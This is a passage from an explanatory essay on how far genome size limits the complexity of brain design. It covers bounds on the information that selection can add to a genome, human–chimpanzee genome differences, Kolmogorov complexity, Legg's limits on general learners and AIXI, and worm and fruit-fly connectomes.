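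Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, derived a bound that doesn't depend on such a specific model. They imagine the same population evolving many times over, with and without selection. If selection makes no difference to where the population ends up, it has added no information. If it forces *n* letters of the genome to particular values that would otherwise be random, it has added 2*n* bits. In general, the information is

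D = Σ ψ(u) log₂ [ψ(u)/φ(u)],

where ψ(u) is the probability of outcome *u* with selection and φ(u) is its probability without.

Hledík and colleagues measure the strength of selection by how unequal individuals are in fitness. If *x* is the share of the population with a given genotype and *w* is that genotype's fitness relative to the average, their measure *C* is the sum of *x w* log₂ *w* over all genotypes. When the fitter half leaves all the offspring, *w* is 2 for that half and *C* is one bit, the same as the older limit. But they prove that the information can grow by up to *kNC* bits per generation, where *N* is the population size and *k* is 2 for sexual species in which selection acts on both parents. The limit scales with *kN* because each generation has *kN* places for parents, and selection can bias every one.

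How near a population gets to this bound depends on how strong selection is. A new variant present in one of *N* copies has a 1/*N* chance of spreading to the whole population by luck alone. Selection could make the spread certain in a single generation by letting only the carrier reproduce. This gains log₂ *N* bits at a cost of log₂ *N*, or one bit per unit of cost. Weak selection leaves most of the spreading to chance and only improves the odds, gaining at most *N* bits per unit of cost. According to Hledík and colleagues, Kimura's and Worden's limits are so strict because both treated the course of selection as deterministic.

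Hledík and colleagues give the example of a population of 10,000 with a modest cost of 0.03 bits, in which selection could add 600 bits per generation, or 6 × 10⁸ bits in a million generations. They say this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection is strong and therefore wasteful, and because changing conditions can undo earlier adaptation.

The next table applies each rate to 250,000 generations.

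| Assumption | Bits per generation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Worden, taking "a small fraction" as a tenth | 0.1 | 3 kilobytes |
| Kimura | 0.29 | 9 kilobytes |
| Half of all offspring fail to reproduce, no recombination | 1 | 31 kilobytes |
| Hledík and colleagues, illustrative values | 600 | 19 megabytes |
| MacKay, with recombination and unlimited variation | 22,000 | 700 megabytes |

This range is too wide for the method to confirm or contradict the estimate of one to two megabytes. To choose every letter in that estimate, selection would have had to add 32 to 64 bits per generation, which is too fast for the older limits but well within the newer one. Chance probably placed most of those letters, so selection could well have added tens or hundreds of kilobytes. The figure of 30 kilobytes is a useful example of what strict assumptions imply, but it isn't an upper limit.

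The caps that people have put on the whole genome by similar reasoning are no firmer. Yudkowsky once derived a maximum of 25 megabytes for the information in the human genome, but *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* reports that a computer simulation contradicted his derivation. (The true amount could still be below 25 megabytes for other reasons.)

Hledík and colleagues also found that a count of functional letters can miss information. They simulated 40 individuals with 1,000 sites, where the better letter at each site raised fitness by only 1%. Selection maintained 88 bits, which took just 0.0012 bits per generation. That is less than a tenth of a bit per site, so any one site would look almost random. If many of the genes' effects on the brain are spread out like this, some of the human–chimpanzee difference may lie in DNA that the constraint studies leave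 out.

### From few bytes to a small step

People often describe the difference as a percentage, which makes it sound smaller than it is. In *Behold the Talking Chimp*, Marcus traces language and everything else that separates us from chimpanzees to changes in no more than about 1.5% of the letters in the genome. That is up to about 45 million of its three billion letters, enough to hold a large program. The difference is compact only because few of those letters appear to matter, and nobody has a list of the ones that do.

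The protein made by *FOXP2*, a gene associated with speech, differs between humans and chimpanzees by two amino acids, an edit of a few bytes. The typical protein also differs by two, so the size of the edit doesn't show that the gene is important. The region around *FOXP2* shows a moderately strong sign of recent selection in humans, but the signal could come from *CFTR*, the gene behind cystic fibrosis, instead. The Broad Institute's *Comparison of human and chimpanzee genomes reveals striking similarities and differences* points out that *CFTR* is in the same region and may have been a target of selection in Europeans.

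A short edit can have a large effect, as with the extra rounds of cell division that could multiply a brain's neurons. This helps the forecasters' case, but it also makes the number of bits a poor measure of how much the brain changed. A count of changed DNA letters doesn't track intelligence, since the chimpanzee line has accumulated about as many mutations as the human line since the split, but its behaviour has changed far less. Luo and colleagues found more fast-changing regions in chimpanzees than in humans (2,517 compared with 1,596), though part of that surplus may come from having fewer chimpanzee genomes with which to filter out individual variation.

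Much of the difference also has nothing to do with the brain. Humans walk upright, and their teeth, skin, diet and diseases differ from those of chimpanzees. In the complete ape genomes, the regions that evolved fastest include the major histocompatibility complex, a cluster of immune genes. Scientific American's *Genes Expressed in Brain Evolving at a Medium Pace* describes a study by Chung-I Wu and others in which genes active in the human brain had evolved more slowly than expected, perhaps because a complex brain tolerates fewer changes to its parts. The study did not measure how much the regulation of those genes changed. Still, probably less than half of the one to two megabytes redesigned the brain, which strengthens the case for a short description.

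A new learning rule would need few bytes, but so would a bigger brain built to the same design, or a longer childhood in which to learn from other people. Thirty kilobytes is about 5,000 words of English text, enough to describe several learning rules in some detail, and one or two megabytes could also specify a fair amount of wiring. The byte count fits all of these explanations about equally well, so it does not show that the brain got a new and better algorithm. It is evidence against a very large body of new innate knowledge, but few people on either side of the debate believe in one. Researchers have to compare the cells and circuits themselves to tell a scaled-up ape brain from a redesigned one.

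There is a further problem with using the comparison to predict how hard it is to build a mind. The list of differences measures what computer scientists call a conditional description length, the length of the shortest program that produces one object when another is already available as input. If *K*(*human*) is the description length of the human design, *K*(*ape*) that of the ancestral ape and *K*(*human* | *ape*) that of the human design given the ape's, then, apart from a small constant,

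*K*(*human*) ≤ *K*(*ape*) + *K*(*human* | *ape*).

The genome comparison shows that the last term is small. It provides no information about *K*(*ape*), which could be almost as large as *K*(*human*). Similarly, a patch for an operating system may be only a few kilobytes long, but it is useless without the operating system.

Nobody can build a chimpanzee, so even if AI developers knew the human–chimpanzee difference, they would lack the system it modifies. By the estimates above, the functional changes since the split amount to perhaps 2% or 3% of the human genome's functional sequence, and nearly all the rest was already present in the common ancestor. Whatever part of that older sequence specifies a brain took hundreds of millions of years to evolve, compared with about six million for the human additions.

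A defender of the argument can fairly reply that engineers don't need to start from a chimpanzee, because they might start from one of their existing learning systems instead. But the relevant quantity is then the length of the remaining design given that system, which a comparison between two ape genomes doesn't measure. The remaining step could be shorter than the one from ape to human if artificial systems already have the parts that evolution added last, or much longer if they lack something that every mammal has.

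## Description length and the machinery that reads the genome

A whole genome, like a list of edits to an ape, can't produce an animal without a system to read it. A count of base pairs leaves that system out. The omission could be large or small, because the length of a description depends on the machine that reads it.

### Why the machine matters

Take a universal machine *U*, meaning one that can run any program that any computer can run. The description length of an object *x* on *U*, which computer scientists also call its Kolmogorov complexity, is

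K_U(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x },

the length in bits of the shortest program *p* that makes *U* output *x*. By the invariance theorem, the choice of machine changes this length by a limited amount. For any two universal machines *U* and *V* there is a constant *c* such that, for every *x*,

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c.

The proof uses an interpreter that lets *U* run *V*'s programs, which a programmer can write because *U* can run any computation. Given this interpreter followed by *V*'s shortest program for *x*, *U* outputs *x*. The constant is the length of the interpreter, which doesn't depend on *x*.

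But the constant can be much longer than the program. Suppose someone draws 32 characters at random from the 26 letters and ten digits. Each takes log₂ 36, or about 5.2 bits, so the whole string takes about 165. On an ordinary machine A, the shortest description is almost certainly the string spelled out. A second machine, B, prints this string whenever a program starts with 0, and otherwise drops the leading 1 and runs the rest as A would. On B the string has a one-bit description, and every other object's shortest description is at most one bit longer than on A. Moving from B to A adds about 165 bits to the string's description, or about 165 times the length of B's program for it. If B came with an operating system built in, the constant could run to billions of bits.

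Mathematicians can ignore the constant when they study ever longer stretches of a sequence, because it eventually becomes negligible. But a brain is a single finite object, and an egg cell is a very unusual machine. The theorem alone doesn't limit how much longer a program for the same brain would be on a computer.

Lower bounds on description length are also hard to establish. No program can compute *K* for every object. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print the first string with a description length above a million bits. That short program would then describe the string in far fewer than a million bits, which is a contradiction. In practice, finding a program for an object shows only that the object's description length is no greater than the program's length, and the true value may be far lower. The genome likewise provides only an upper bound.

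### What goes into a newborn's brain

The wiring of a newborn's brain, *b*, depends on the genome *G*, the initial state of the egg cell *E*, the laws of physics and chemistry *P*, the inputs that reach the fetus in the womb *I*, and the outcomes of chance events *R*. A computer program that contained all of these could in principle simulate development and print the wiring. So, apart from small terms for joining the parts,

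K(b) ≤ K(G) + K(E | G) + K(P) + K(I) + K(R) + c,

where *c* covers the code that runs the simulation and reads out the result. K(E | G) is the length of whatever the program must add about the egg when it already has the genome. A count of DNA alone supports a much weaker claim:

K(b | E, P, I, R) ≤ K(G) + c.

The brain has a short description for a reader who already has the egg, the womb, the physics and a record of the chance events in development. The estimate of 25 to 120 megabytes covers only K(G), the description length of the genome.

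If *b* is the brain of one particular baby, chance probably contributes by far the largest term. De Domenico (2025) points out in *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* that a genome passes on mechanisms for forming connections, but these don't fix the outcome, because developmental noise, random variation in gene activity and the environment all affect it. *R* has to include every detail that chance determines.

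But an engineer needs only a normal newborn brain, not a copy of a particular baby's. The program can therefore replace real chance with a pseudo-random generator, a few lines of code whose output looks random, and *R* shrinks to almost nothing. The program then prints a brain that could have existed, even if no baby ever had it. So the description can be short even if a large share of the wiring is random.

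Two of the same terms may give brains common features that owe little to DNA, since physics is the same for everyone and human eggs are presumably much alike. *Lost in translation* does not account for them when it argues that the genome must be the main source of what brains have in common. The argument is that people can share a brain architecture only as far as the genome, the environment and their interaction specify it identically, and that environments vary.

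The womb's inputs are the hardest term to estimate. A small input can have a large effect. *The Genomic Code* (Mitchell and Cheney, 2024) points out that temperature determines sex in some reptiles and amphibians, and that the same ant genome can produce a worker or a queen. An input that chooses between two forms adds only one bit to the description, however much the forms differ, because the description already contains the instructions for both. Most of what a womb provides, such as warmth and oxygen, is also easy to describe. Sensory information is not so easy to describe, but most of it arrives after birth.

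### How much the egg adds

Developmental systems theory, a tradition in the philosophy of biology, treats the genome as one of many inherited resources, none of which has a privileged role. Others include the cell, its surroundings and, in some species, culture. If that is right, a count of base pairs could miss much of the description. Ellerman (2021), in *Generative Mechanisms*, makes the related point that codes in general need a mechanism to implement them. His examples include the machinery that carries out the genetic code and the growing embryo, where a cell's position acts as the code. A few bits of position may be enough to select a complex cell type, but only because the mechanism can already make it.

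The objection is correct that the genome can't do anything alone, but a resource can be essential and still hold little information. A fetus dies without oxygen, yet "supply oxygen" is a short instruction. Description length depends on how many bits each resource adds, which can be roughly estimated for some of the egg's contents.

Mitochondria, which supply a cell with energy, have their own DNA, which a child inherits from the mother. This DNA has about 16,600 base pairs, or four kilobytes. The egg's main DNA also has chemical marks that affect which genes are active. The best-studied kind, methylation, occurs mostly at about 28 million positions in one copy of the human genome. Recording whether each position has a mark takes at most 3.5 megabytes, and the early embryo erases many of these marks. The egg also contains proteins. Listing the amounts of 20,000 different proteins, at 20 bits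 each, takes 50 kilobytes.

Describing how the proteins are arranged could take far more information. If development depended on the amount of every protein in each of a thousand regions of the egg, the list would grow to 50 megabytes, about as much as many estimates of the functional genome. Identical twins are good evidence against this in humans. An early embryo can split in two, and each part forms a complete person from a different portion of the original egg, so development can't require a detailed map of the whole egg's interior.

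Much of what remains may not need a separate description. Mitchell and Cheney note that the previous generation's genome directed the production of the egg's proteins and the packaging of its DNA. A mother's genome is very similar to her child's, so a program that has *G* may be able to compute most of *E*. But this only moves the problem back a generation, because the mother's genome acted inside a cell that came from her own mother's egg, and so on through an unbroken chain of cells.

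The program could search for the egg's state instead of storing it. Given the genome, it would look for an egg that grows into an animal whose own eggs are in the same state. If only one state fits, the egg adds almost no bits, and if a million fit, choosing among them takes about 20 bits. Nobody knows how many fit for humans, but for some organisms the number is certainly more than one. When an experimenter reverses a row of surface hairs on a *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, its descendants keep the reversed row for many generations with no change to their DNA.

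### The genome as a compressed model

Mitchell and Cheney compare the genome to the narrow middle layer of an autoencoder, a type of neural network. The network's encoder compresses an input, such as a picture of a horse, into the few numbers this layer can hold, and its decoder rebuilds the picture from them. After training on many pictures of horses, the decoder can turn new numbers into pictures of new horses. In the analogy, evolution is the encoder and the developing embryo is the decoder.

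They chose a variational autoencoder, whose middle layer holds ranges of values instead of exact ones, so the outputs vary while still looking like horses. Animals with the same genome vary too, though their randomness comes from noise in the decoding. The analogy also fits the indirect way genes affect the body, since DNA doesn't have a separate instruction for each part. On their account, DNA directly encodes how strongly molecules stick to one another and to stretches of DNA, and the combined effect of many such affinities steers each cell toward one type or another.

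An embryo differs from an image generator because it builds its own decoder as it grows. The genome specifies the proteins that read it, and each new type of cell makes some stretches of DNA accessible and closes off others. The comparison at first seems to help the objection because the decoder in a typical image generator has far more adjustable numbers than the middle layer, so measuring only the middle layer would badly underestimate the length of the description.

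In this respect the genome resembles a self-extracting archive, a compressed file that includes most of the code for unpacking itself but still needs a running computer. Mitchell and Cheney accept that the genome and egg together could count as the generative model, with the genome as its compressed part. They don't estimate the size of either, and they leave open how much the cell's self-organizing physics contributes.

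### Structure that comes from physics

Physics governs how proteins fold, how cells stick together and how a membrane stretches, so a genome doesn't have to encode any of this. A simulated organism, however, needs a simulated physics. The neuroscientist Christopher Cherniak thinks physics also provides some of the brain's large-scale anatomy. He calls the idea non-genomic nativism, because the structure would be innate without coming from the genes. This would ease the genomic bottleneck, since the genome could leave that structure out.

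His evidence comes from the placement of the brain's parts. Cherniak (1994), in *Component placement optimization in the brain*, examined the clusters of neurons in the roundworm *C. elegans*. Eleven clusters along the body can be arranged in 11!, or about 40 million, orders. A computer search of all of them found none that needed less total wiring than the worm's own. Cherniak, Mokhtarzada and colleagues (2002), in *Global Optimization of Cerebral Cortex Layout*, applied the idea to macaques and cats. Because they lacked data on the lengths of connections, they counted how often two connected areas were not neighbours. They drew three samples of 100 billion random layouts for 39 areas of the cat's cortex, and none scored better than the real one.

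However, the real layout isn't the best possible for those 39 areas. A simple genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies layouts and keeps the better ones, quickly found layouts that scored better. Cherniak and colleagues reply that part of an optimal layout need not be optimal on its own, and the 39 areas are only some of the cat's 57. Their measure is also indirect. In random layouts of the worm's clusters, it correlated only weakly with wire length, although the layouts that scored best on it did have very little wire.

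Even if the layout of the whole cortex is perfect, physics would save the genome very little information. Choosing one order for the worm's clusters takes log₂ 40,000,000, or about 25 bits. Choosing one of the roughly 4 × 10⁷⁶ layouts for the cat's 57 areas takes 254 bits, or 32 bytes. The result also derives the areas' positions from given connections, so it doesn't explain why two areas connect. Perhaps areas connect partly because they are close. Trade between U.S. states scored perfectly on the same measure, presumably in part because states trade with their neighbours. In the cortex, the data fit "if connected, then adjacent" better than the reverse, but Cherniak and colleagues leave the direction of causation open.

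Physics probably saves more description length in the shapes of individual neurons, whose branches also seem to keep wiring short. But a genome would reuse the same growth rules across billions of neurons rather than specify each branch, so physics can at most shorten those rules.

A computer program has to include whatever the embryo gets from physics. This needn't take many bits, which helps the forecasters' argument. The rule "place the parts so that the total wire is shortest" is one sentence, and the equations and constants that govern ordinary chemistry fit on a few pages.

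### What a cell without a brain has in common with an egg

Defenders of a short description can also reply that most of an egg's machinery has nothing to do with brains. Baker's yeast, a single-celled fungus, has nearly 6,000 genes and, by the count De Domenico uses, about 170,000 pairwise interactions among them. Like a human egg, it has membranes, mitochondria and the equipment to turn genes into proteins. Yeast has no neurons, so whatever it shares with a human egg can't contain a design for a brain.

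To estimate how much of the brain's design could come from the egg rather than the genome, suppose a program already has a working yeast cell, *Y*. It then needs only K(E | G, Y) bits to specify the egg. Those bits describe the differences between a human egg and yeast that the genome doesn't already determine. Anything brain-specific in the egg must be among them, and the rough figures above suggest that there are few such bits.

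It is a weaker answer to how long the program would be on a computer, because a computer doesn't come with the machinery of a yeast cell. That shared machinery also matters to brains. Yeast exports proteins by fusing small sacs with its outer membrane, and neurons use related molecules to release the chemicals that carry signals across synapses. Evolution could build synapses partly from parts that already existed. A program that starts from nothing also has to describe those parts, or something else that does their job.

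Engineers can often take the second course. An artificial neuron needs no membrane and doesn't have to stay alive, so software doesn't need much of the cell's machinery. Leaving out the part of the genome that specifies this machinery would shorten the program. On present evidence, counting the egg and physics probably doesn't increase the description from tens of megabytes to gigabytes. But this judgment covers only the parts that people can estimate, and nobody has written the full program and measured it.

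### Short programs that take too long

A short program may still take too long to run to be useful. A program that finds the best layout of the cat's cortical areas by trying every possible layout is simple to write, but Cherniak and colleagues describe the search as "cosmically unfeasible". At 10¹⁸ layouts per second, it would take about 10⁴¹ times the age of the universe. Tissue doesn't have to search exhaustively. For the worm, Cherniak and colleagues found that an algorithm can derive a layout from the connections by treating them as forces pulling on the parts.

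A direct simulation of development has the same problem. A newborn has roughly 3 × 10²⁶ atoms. If the fetus averages a tenth of that over nine months, and a program updates every atom once per femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds), a typical step in molecular simulations, the total is about 7 × 10⁴⁷ updates. A computer doing 10¹⁸ updates per second would need more than a trillion times the age of the universe to finish.

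A coarser simulation that modeled whole cells would run much faster, but it could no longer derive from the laws of physics how strongly each protein sticks to each stretch of DNA. Someone would have to measure these affinities, or find rules that predict them, and add them to the program, so faster simulations of this kind tend to need longer programs.

Computer scientists express this trade-off with a time-limited version of description length. Let K^t(x) be the length of the shortest program that outputs *x* within *t* steps. Tightening the time limit can increase this length but never reduce it. The bound from the genome applies to K(b), which has no time limit. A forecaster who expects people to build a mind needs K^t(b), or the equivalent for some other capable learner, with a practical value of *t*. An embryo develops in nine months because all its molecules move at once. So the genome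 is a short, fast program when a living cell runs it, but it may be impractically slow on a computer.

There may be another program that is both short and fast. Engineers don't have to reproduce development atom by atom. If simple rules generate most of the wiring that matters, a computer could apply them directly. The genome's size makes such rules plausible but doesn't prove that they exist.

### Limits on a general learner

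In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, which first appeared in 2006, Legg (2018) examined how short a very general learner can be. The learner is a program that sees the beginning of a sequence of zeros and ones and predicts the next digit. It learns a sequence if, after some point, it never makes another mistake. It has unlimited data, memory and time.

Some simple predictors can learn very complex sequences. One that always predicts 0 will learn any sequence that eventually becomes all zeros, even if a million random digits come first. But every predictor *p* fails on some sequence that is hardly more complex than *p*. A program can generate this sequence by running *p*, writing the opposite of its prediction, giving *p* that digit, and repeating, so that *p* is wrong every time. The program consists of *p* and a few extra instructions, so its length is at most K(p) +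 c.

Legg's theorem follows in two steps. Suppose *p* can learn every sequence with a description length of up to *n* bits. It can't learn the sequence that contradicts it, so that sequence must have a description length above *n*. Therefore

K(p) > n − c.

A predictor that can learn every sequence up to a given complexity must itself be about that complex. A learner of 50 megabytes, or 400 million bits, will fail on some sequence that a program of little more than 400 million bits can produce. Legg adds that beyond moderate complexity, Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits what mathematicians can prove about such predictors.

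Legg's result rules out a compact program that can learn everything, but human learning doesn't require one. The proof uses a sequence constructed to defeat one particular learner, and the natural world is unlikely to produce such a sequence. Like the no-free-lunch theorem, the result is compatible with a small program that learns the regularities people encounter.

Legg also shows that the limit is nearly attainable. A predictor only slightly longer than *n* bits can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n* by running all programs of up to *n* bits in parallel and following one whose output matches the data so far. There are about 2ⁿ⁺¹ such programs, or around 10³⁰¹ when *n* is 1,000 bits (125 bytes). The predictor must also contain the number of these programs that produce digits forever, which no general method can compute. The predictor therefore exists, but nobody could write it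 down or run it for large *n*.

AIXI is an even clearer example of a learner that is short to define and impossible to run. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2000 as a mathematical ideal of a general agent, which chooses actions as well as making predictions. AIXI considers every program that could be producing its observations and rewards, and discards those that don't fit what has happened so far. It gives each remaining program *q* the weight 2^(−|q|), where |q| is the program's length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. It then picks the action with the highest expected reward under these weights. The weighting comes from Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction. Legg notes that a predictor based on this theory quickly learns to predict any computable sequence.

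The definition fits in one line of mathematics. This doesn't contradict Legg's theorem, which covers only predictors that a computer can run. No program can compute AIXI or Solomonoff's predictions exactly, because both involve infinitely many programs and there is no general way to tell which of those will ever produce an output.

A time limit makes a similar learner computable. A predictor could try all programs of up to a billion bits, drop any that takes more than 10²⁰ steps per digit, and follow the first that fits the data. It would eventually learn every sequence that such programs can generate within the limit. The predictor would need only a few hundred bytes of code, so its description length is far below a billion bits. This is consistent with Legg's theorem, because the sequence that contradicts its predictions takes much longer than 10²⁰ steps per digit to compute. The predictor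 would have about 2^(1,000,000,000) programs to check.

A short program for a very general learner therefore exists whatever the size of the human genome, but its existence means little without a limit on its running time. Children learn in real time, which is evidence that a fast learner is possible. A computer could run a copy of a newborn's brain without simulating its development, but listing the wiring would take hundreds of terabytes or more, and a program that generated the same wiring from the genome might never finish. Whether a program can be both short and fast depends on how much of a real brain's wiring follows from simple rules.

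## Wiring diagrams of small animals

Connectomes of a few small animals are now nearly complete, so researchers can check how regular their wiring is. The two best-studied animals are the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*. Both genomes are large enough to list the connections that recur across individuals. Even so, a good deal of the wiring varies, and much of what recurs can be described far more briefly than by listing each connection.

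### The worm

The worm has 302 neurons. A table recording whether each neuron connects to each neuron has 302², or 91,204, entries of one bit each, which is about 11 kilobytes. Koulakov and colleagues compare this with the worm's genome, which has about 10⁸ base pairs and can hold 2 × 10⁸ bits, enough for more than 2,000 copies of the table. Even if 99% of the genome were junk, the rest could hold about 20 copies.

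Stereotypy is the degree to which the same neurons and connections recur across members of a species. If genomes specified wiring whenever they had room, worms with the same DNA would have the same connections. Biologists long assumed something close to this. Koulakov and colleagues call the worm's wiring "highly stereotyped", and *Hub connectivity, neuronal diversity, and gene expression in the Caenorhabditis elegans connectome* describes its neurons' positions and connections as stereotypical.

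Witvliet, Mulcahy and colleagues (2021), in *Connectomes across development reveal principles of brain maturation*, tested this on eight genetically identical worms, aged from hatching to adulthood and raised in the same laboratory conditions. The researchers imaged thin slices of each brain with an electron microscope and traced 204 cells. They counted two cells as connected if they shared at least one synapse.

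About 43% of the connections in an adult worm were stable, meaning they were present from birth and kept their relative strength. Another 14% grew stronger or weaker in a consistent way as the worms matured. The remaining 43% followed no consistent pattern and did not appear in every animal. These variable connections were weak, averaging 1.4 synapses compared with 6.6 for stable ones, and contained only 16% of all synapses. Witvliet and colleagues found that mistaken synapses between neighbouring fibres couldn't explain how common the variable connections were. Only two of the eight worms were adults, though, so the exact percentages may change with more animals.

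The worms' wiring therefore differed even though they had the same genes, nearly the same surroundings and a genome with ample room to list the connections. Chance during development or small differences in experience must account for the variation.

The layout of the brain varied much less. Nerve fibres had nearly their final shapes and relative positions by hatching, and fibres that touched then almost always still touched in adults. Between hatching and adulthood, the number of synapses grew from about 1,300 to 8,000, and the number of connections rose 2.4-fold. New connections were more likely between cells with a larger area of contact. So the worm may get much of its wiring from rules that determine where fibres grow, which would also explain why a neuron among unusual neighbours makes different synapses.

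Precision also depended on cell type. The output connections of motor neurons, which drive muscles, varied least. Those of modulatory neurons, which release chemicals over a wider area, varied more. Witvliet and colleagues suggest that precise synapse placement matters less for these neurons.

A similar mixture appears in the larva of *Platynereis*, a marine worm. *Inter-individual stereotypy of the Platynereis larval visual connectome* compared the visual circuits of two larvae and found all the major connections in both. But the strengths of connections among cell groups had a correlation of only 0.62 between the two larvae.

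### Whether a fly's wiring fits into its genome

The fly is a harder test. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) maps the brain of an adult female, with 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses between them. Software traced the neurons, and correcting its mistakes took about 33 person-years. The map, called FlyWire, has 2.7 million connections of at least five synapses, a threshold that removes many false connections. A companion paper, *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* (Schlegel, Yin and colleagues, 2024), counts 15.1 million connections without a threshold.

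Two newer maps include the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. A team led from Harvard and Princeton published one in June 2026, according to *Researchers Publish First Complete Connectome of Fruit Fly Brain and 'Spinal Cord'* (Business News This Week). *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome of the Drosophila male central nervous system* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) describes the other, the first of a male. It has about 166,000 neurons and 25.6 million connections. *Cell* published the final version of the paper in September 2026 as *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*.

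A list of *m* connections among *N* neurons singles out *m* of the *N*² possible ordered pairs. When most pairs are unconnected, this takes about

*m* × (log₂(*N*²/*m*) + 1.44) bits.

That is about 12 bits for each of the 15.1 million connections in FlyWire. A full address for one neuron would take 17 bits, but an ordered list, like the list of chimpanzee edits, needs only the distance from one entry to the next. The fly's reference genome has about 140 million base pairs, so it holds at most 280 million bits, or 35 megabytes.

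| Wiring | Megabytes | Share of the animal's raw genome |
|---|---|---|
| Worm, yes-or-no table for 302 neurons | 0.011 | 0.05% |
| Female fly brain, connections of five or more synapses | 4.8 | 14% |
| Female fly brain, all recorded connections | 22 | 63% |
| Male fly brain and nerve cord, all recorded connections | 37 | 105% |

These figures leave out the strengths of the connections, which would add about four bits per connection, and any connections missing from the maps. The male's images contain about 312 million synapses, but only 40.1% have both ends attached to a traced neuron. This is why Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain* gives 125 million, while The New Indian Express' *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain* gives more than 300 million. A complete list would probably be too long to fit in the genome.

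But a genome doesn't need to list connections that vary at random. A list of the fly's stronger connections would take up about a seventh of its raw genome, so limited genome capacity alone doesn't explain why flies rely on cell types and wiring rules. In contrast, a list of the connections in the human cortex would take several hundred thousand human genomes.

There are more likely reasons why the genome doesn't list the brain's connections. An embryo couldn't use a list of numbered neurons, because young neurons have no numbers and a growing fibre can respond only to the molecules and cells around it. Short designs also evolve and persist more easily than long ones. Finally, a list would fail if the number of neurons changed.

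### Comparing one fly with another

Schlegel and colleagues compared FlyWire with the hemibrain, an earlier map of about half of another female fly's brain. They grouped neurons into types and checked which connections between types appeared in both flies. Of the connections in the hemibrain, 53% also appeared in FlyWire. A connection with a single synapse in the hemibrain had a 42% chance of appearing in a given half of the FlyWire brain, while one with more than ten synapses had a chance of over 90%. These stronger connections made up 16% of the total but contained about 79% of the synapses.

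The left and right halves of the FlyWire brain matched only slightly better, at about 60%. The two halves share their genes and most of their experience, so most of the mismatch between the flies probably comes from chance during development or errors in the maps, rather than from differences in genes or experience.

Schlegel and colleagues simulated the known faults of the mapping process by randomly adding and removing synapses. These faults alone could account for 65% of the observed differences in connection strength between the two halves of the brain. The flies' wiring is therefore probably more alike than it appears in the raw comparison, although some real variation remains. For example, one descending neuron receives 34 synapses from a particular partner on the right side of the FlyWire brain and none on the left side or in the hemibrain.

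The strength of a connection is only roughly the same from one fly to another. Connections with 30 synapses in the hemibrain have an average of 29 in FlyWire, but a quarter of them have fewer than 13. Neuron counts match far more closely. The two halves of the central brain, which lies between the optic lobes, differ by only 27 neurons out of more than 32,000.

### How cell types compress a connectome

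Suppose a brain has 100 neurons of type A, 50 of type B and 10 of type C. A table of connections between individual neurons has 160², or 25,600, entries. If all neurons of a type connect in the same way, a much smaller table can replace it. Each entry below gives the number of synapses that one neuron of the row's type makes onto each neuron of the column's type.

| | Onto A | Onto B | Onto C |
|---|---|---|---|
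| From A | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| From B | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| From C | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The 8 in the first row describes 5,000 pairs of neurons, because each of the 100 A neurons connects to each of the 50 B neurons. At five bits per entry, the small table takes 45 bits, plus 21 bits for the three population sizes, while the large table would take 128,000 bits.

Real neurons of one type rarely connect so uniformly. The table needs an extra rule about distance if each A neuron contacts only the nearest B neurons, or a probability if it contacts B neurons at random. If a particular A neuron reliably connects to a particular B neuron for some other reason, the table cannot record that pairing unless A and B are split into smaller types.

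Schlegel and colleagues defined a type as a group of neurons that each resemble a group of neurons in another brain more than they resemble any other neuron in their own. They adopted this definition after failing to find about a third of the hemibrain's proposed types in FlyWire, apparently because many of those types reflected the quirks of one fly. The new types seem more durable, because Berg and colleagues revised the types of only about 4% of FlyWire's neurons when they added the male fly to the comparison. The earlier comparison had required revising more than 44% of the hemibrain's types.

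In FlyWire, 131,811 neurons reduce to 8,453 types, or about 16 neurons per type. If the number of connections falls by the same factor, about a million type-to-type connections remain. Identifying the receiving type takes 13 bits, so the list would be about 1.6 megabytes. Keeping only the strongest 16% would leave about 250 kilobytes, roughly a ninetieth of the 22 megabytes for all the connections between individual neurons. Schlegel and colleagues suggest that lossy compression of this kind could be how the genomic bottleneck works. (They don't calculate a size, and 250 kilobytes leaves out the instructions for making each type and putting it in the right place.)

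The compression is very uneven, however. Of the types that Schlegel and colleagues matched between the two flies, 59% have only one neuron in each half of the brain. For these neurons, a table of types is almost as detailed as a list of neurons, and the main saving comes from one side mirroring the other. The optic lobes, which contain more than half of the fly's neurons, compress far better because they repeat the same circuits across the visual field.

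The central brain of a fly looks more like thousands of separately specified parts than like a simple circuit repeated many times. This supports Zador's emphasis on innate wiring, at least for flies.

Schlegel and colleagues also cite a model of much of the fly's visual system that has only 734 free parameters, because neurons of the same type share parameters. The model took its wiring from a connectome, and the parameters cover only what the connectome left unknown, so the 734 numbers alone don't describe the visual system.

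### From cell types to wiring rules

A type table may itself have a shorter description. Koulakov and colleagues mention rules that connect cells according to the molecules on their surfaces. Suppose there are 14 of these markers, and each type of neuron either has or lacks each one. That allows 2¹⁴, or 16,384, combinations, enough to give every type in FlyWire its own. Recording the markers of 8,453 types takes about 118,000 bits, and a table of which markers attract which takes another 196 bits, for a total of about 15 kilobytes instead of 250.

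But this code can produce at most about 2^(118,500) different type tables, a tiny fraction of the possible tables. It would work only if the fly's wiring had the kind of regularity the code can express. For example, if neurons with marker X attract neurons with marker Y, every X neuron should connect to every Y neuron it touches, which would produce filled blocks in the connection table.

In the worm, a neuron's connections are related to its history as well as to its active genes. Pathak, Chatterjee and Sinha (*Developmental trajectory of Caenorhabditis elegans nervous system governs its structural organization*, 2020) found that worm neurons are more likely to connect to neurons like themselves. For synapses, the strongest factor was whether two neurons were a left–right pair, followed by whether they formed at about the same time, had fibres of similar length and had a common ancestry.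 Varier and Kaiser (*Neural Development Features*, 2011) found that most pairs of neurons joined by long-distance connections form early and at around the same time. Varier and Kaiser suggest that these neurons may make contact while they are still close together.

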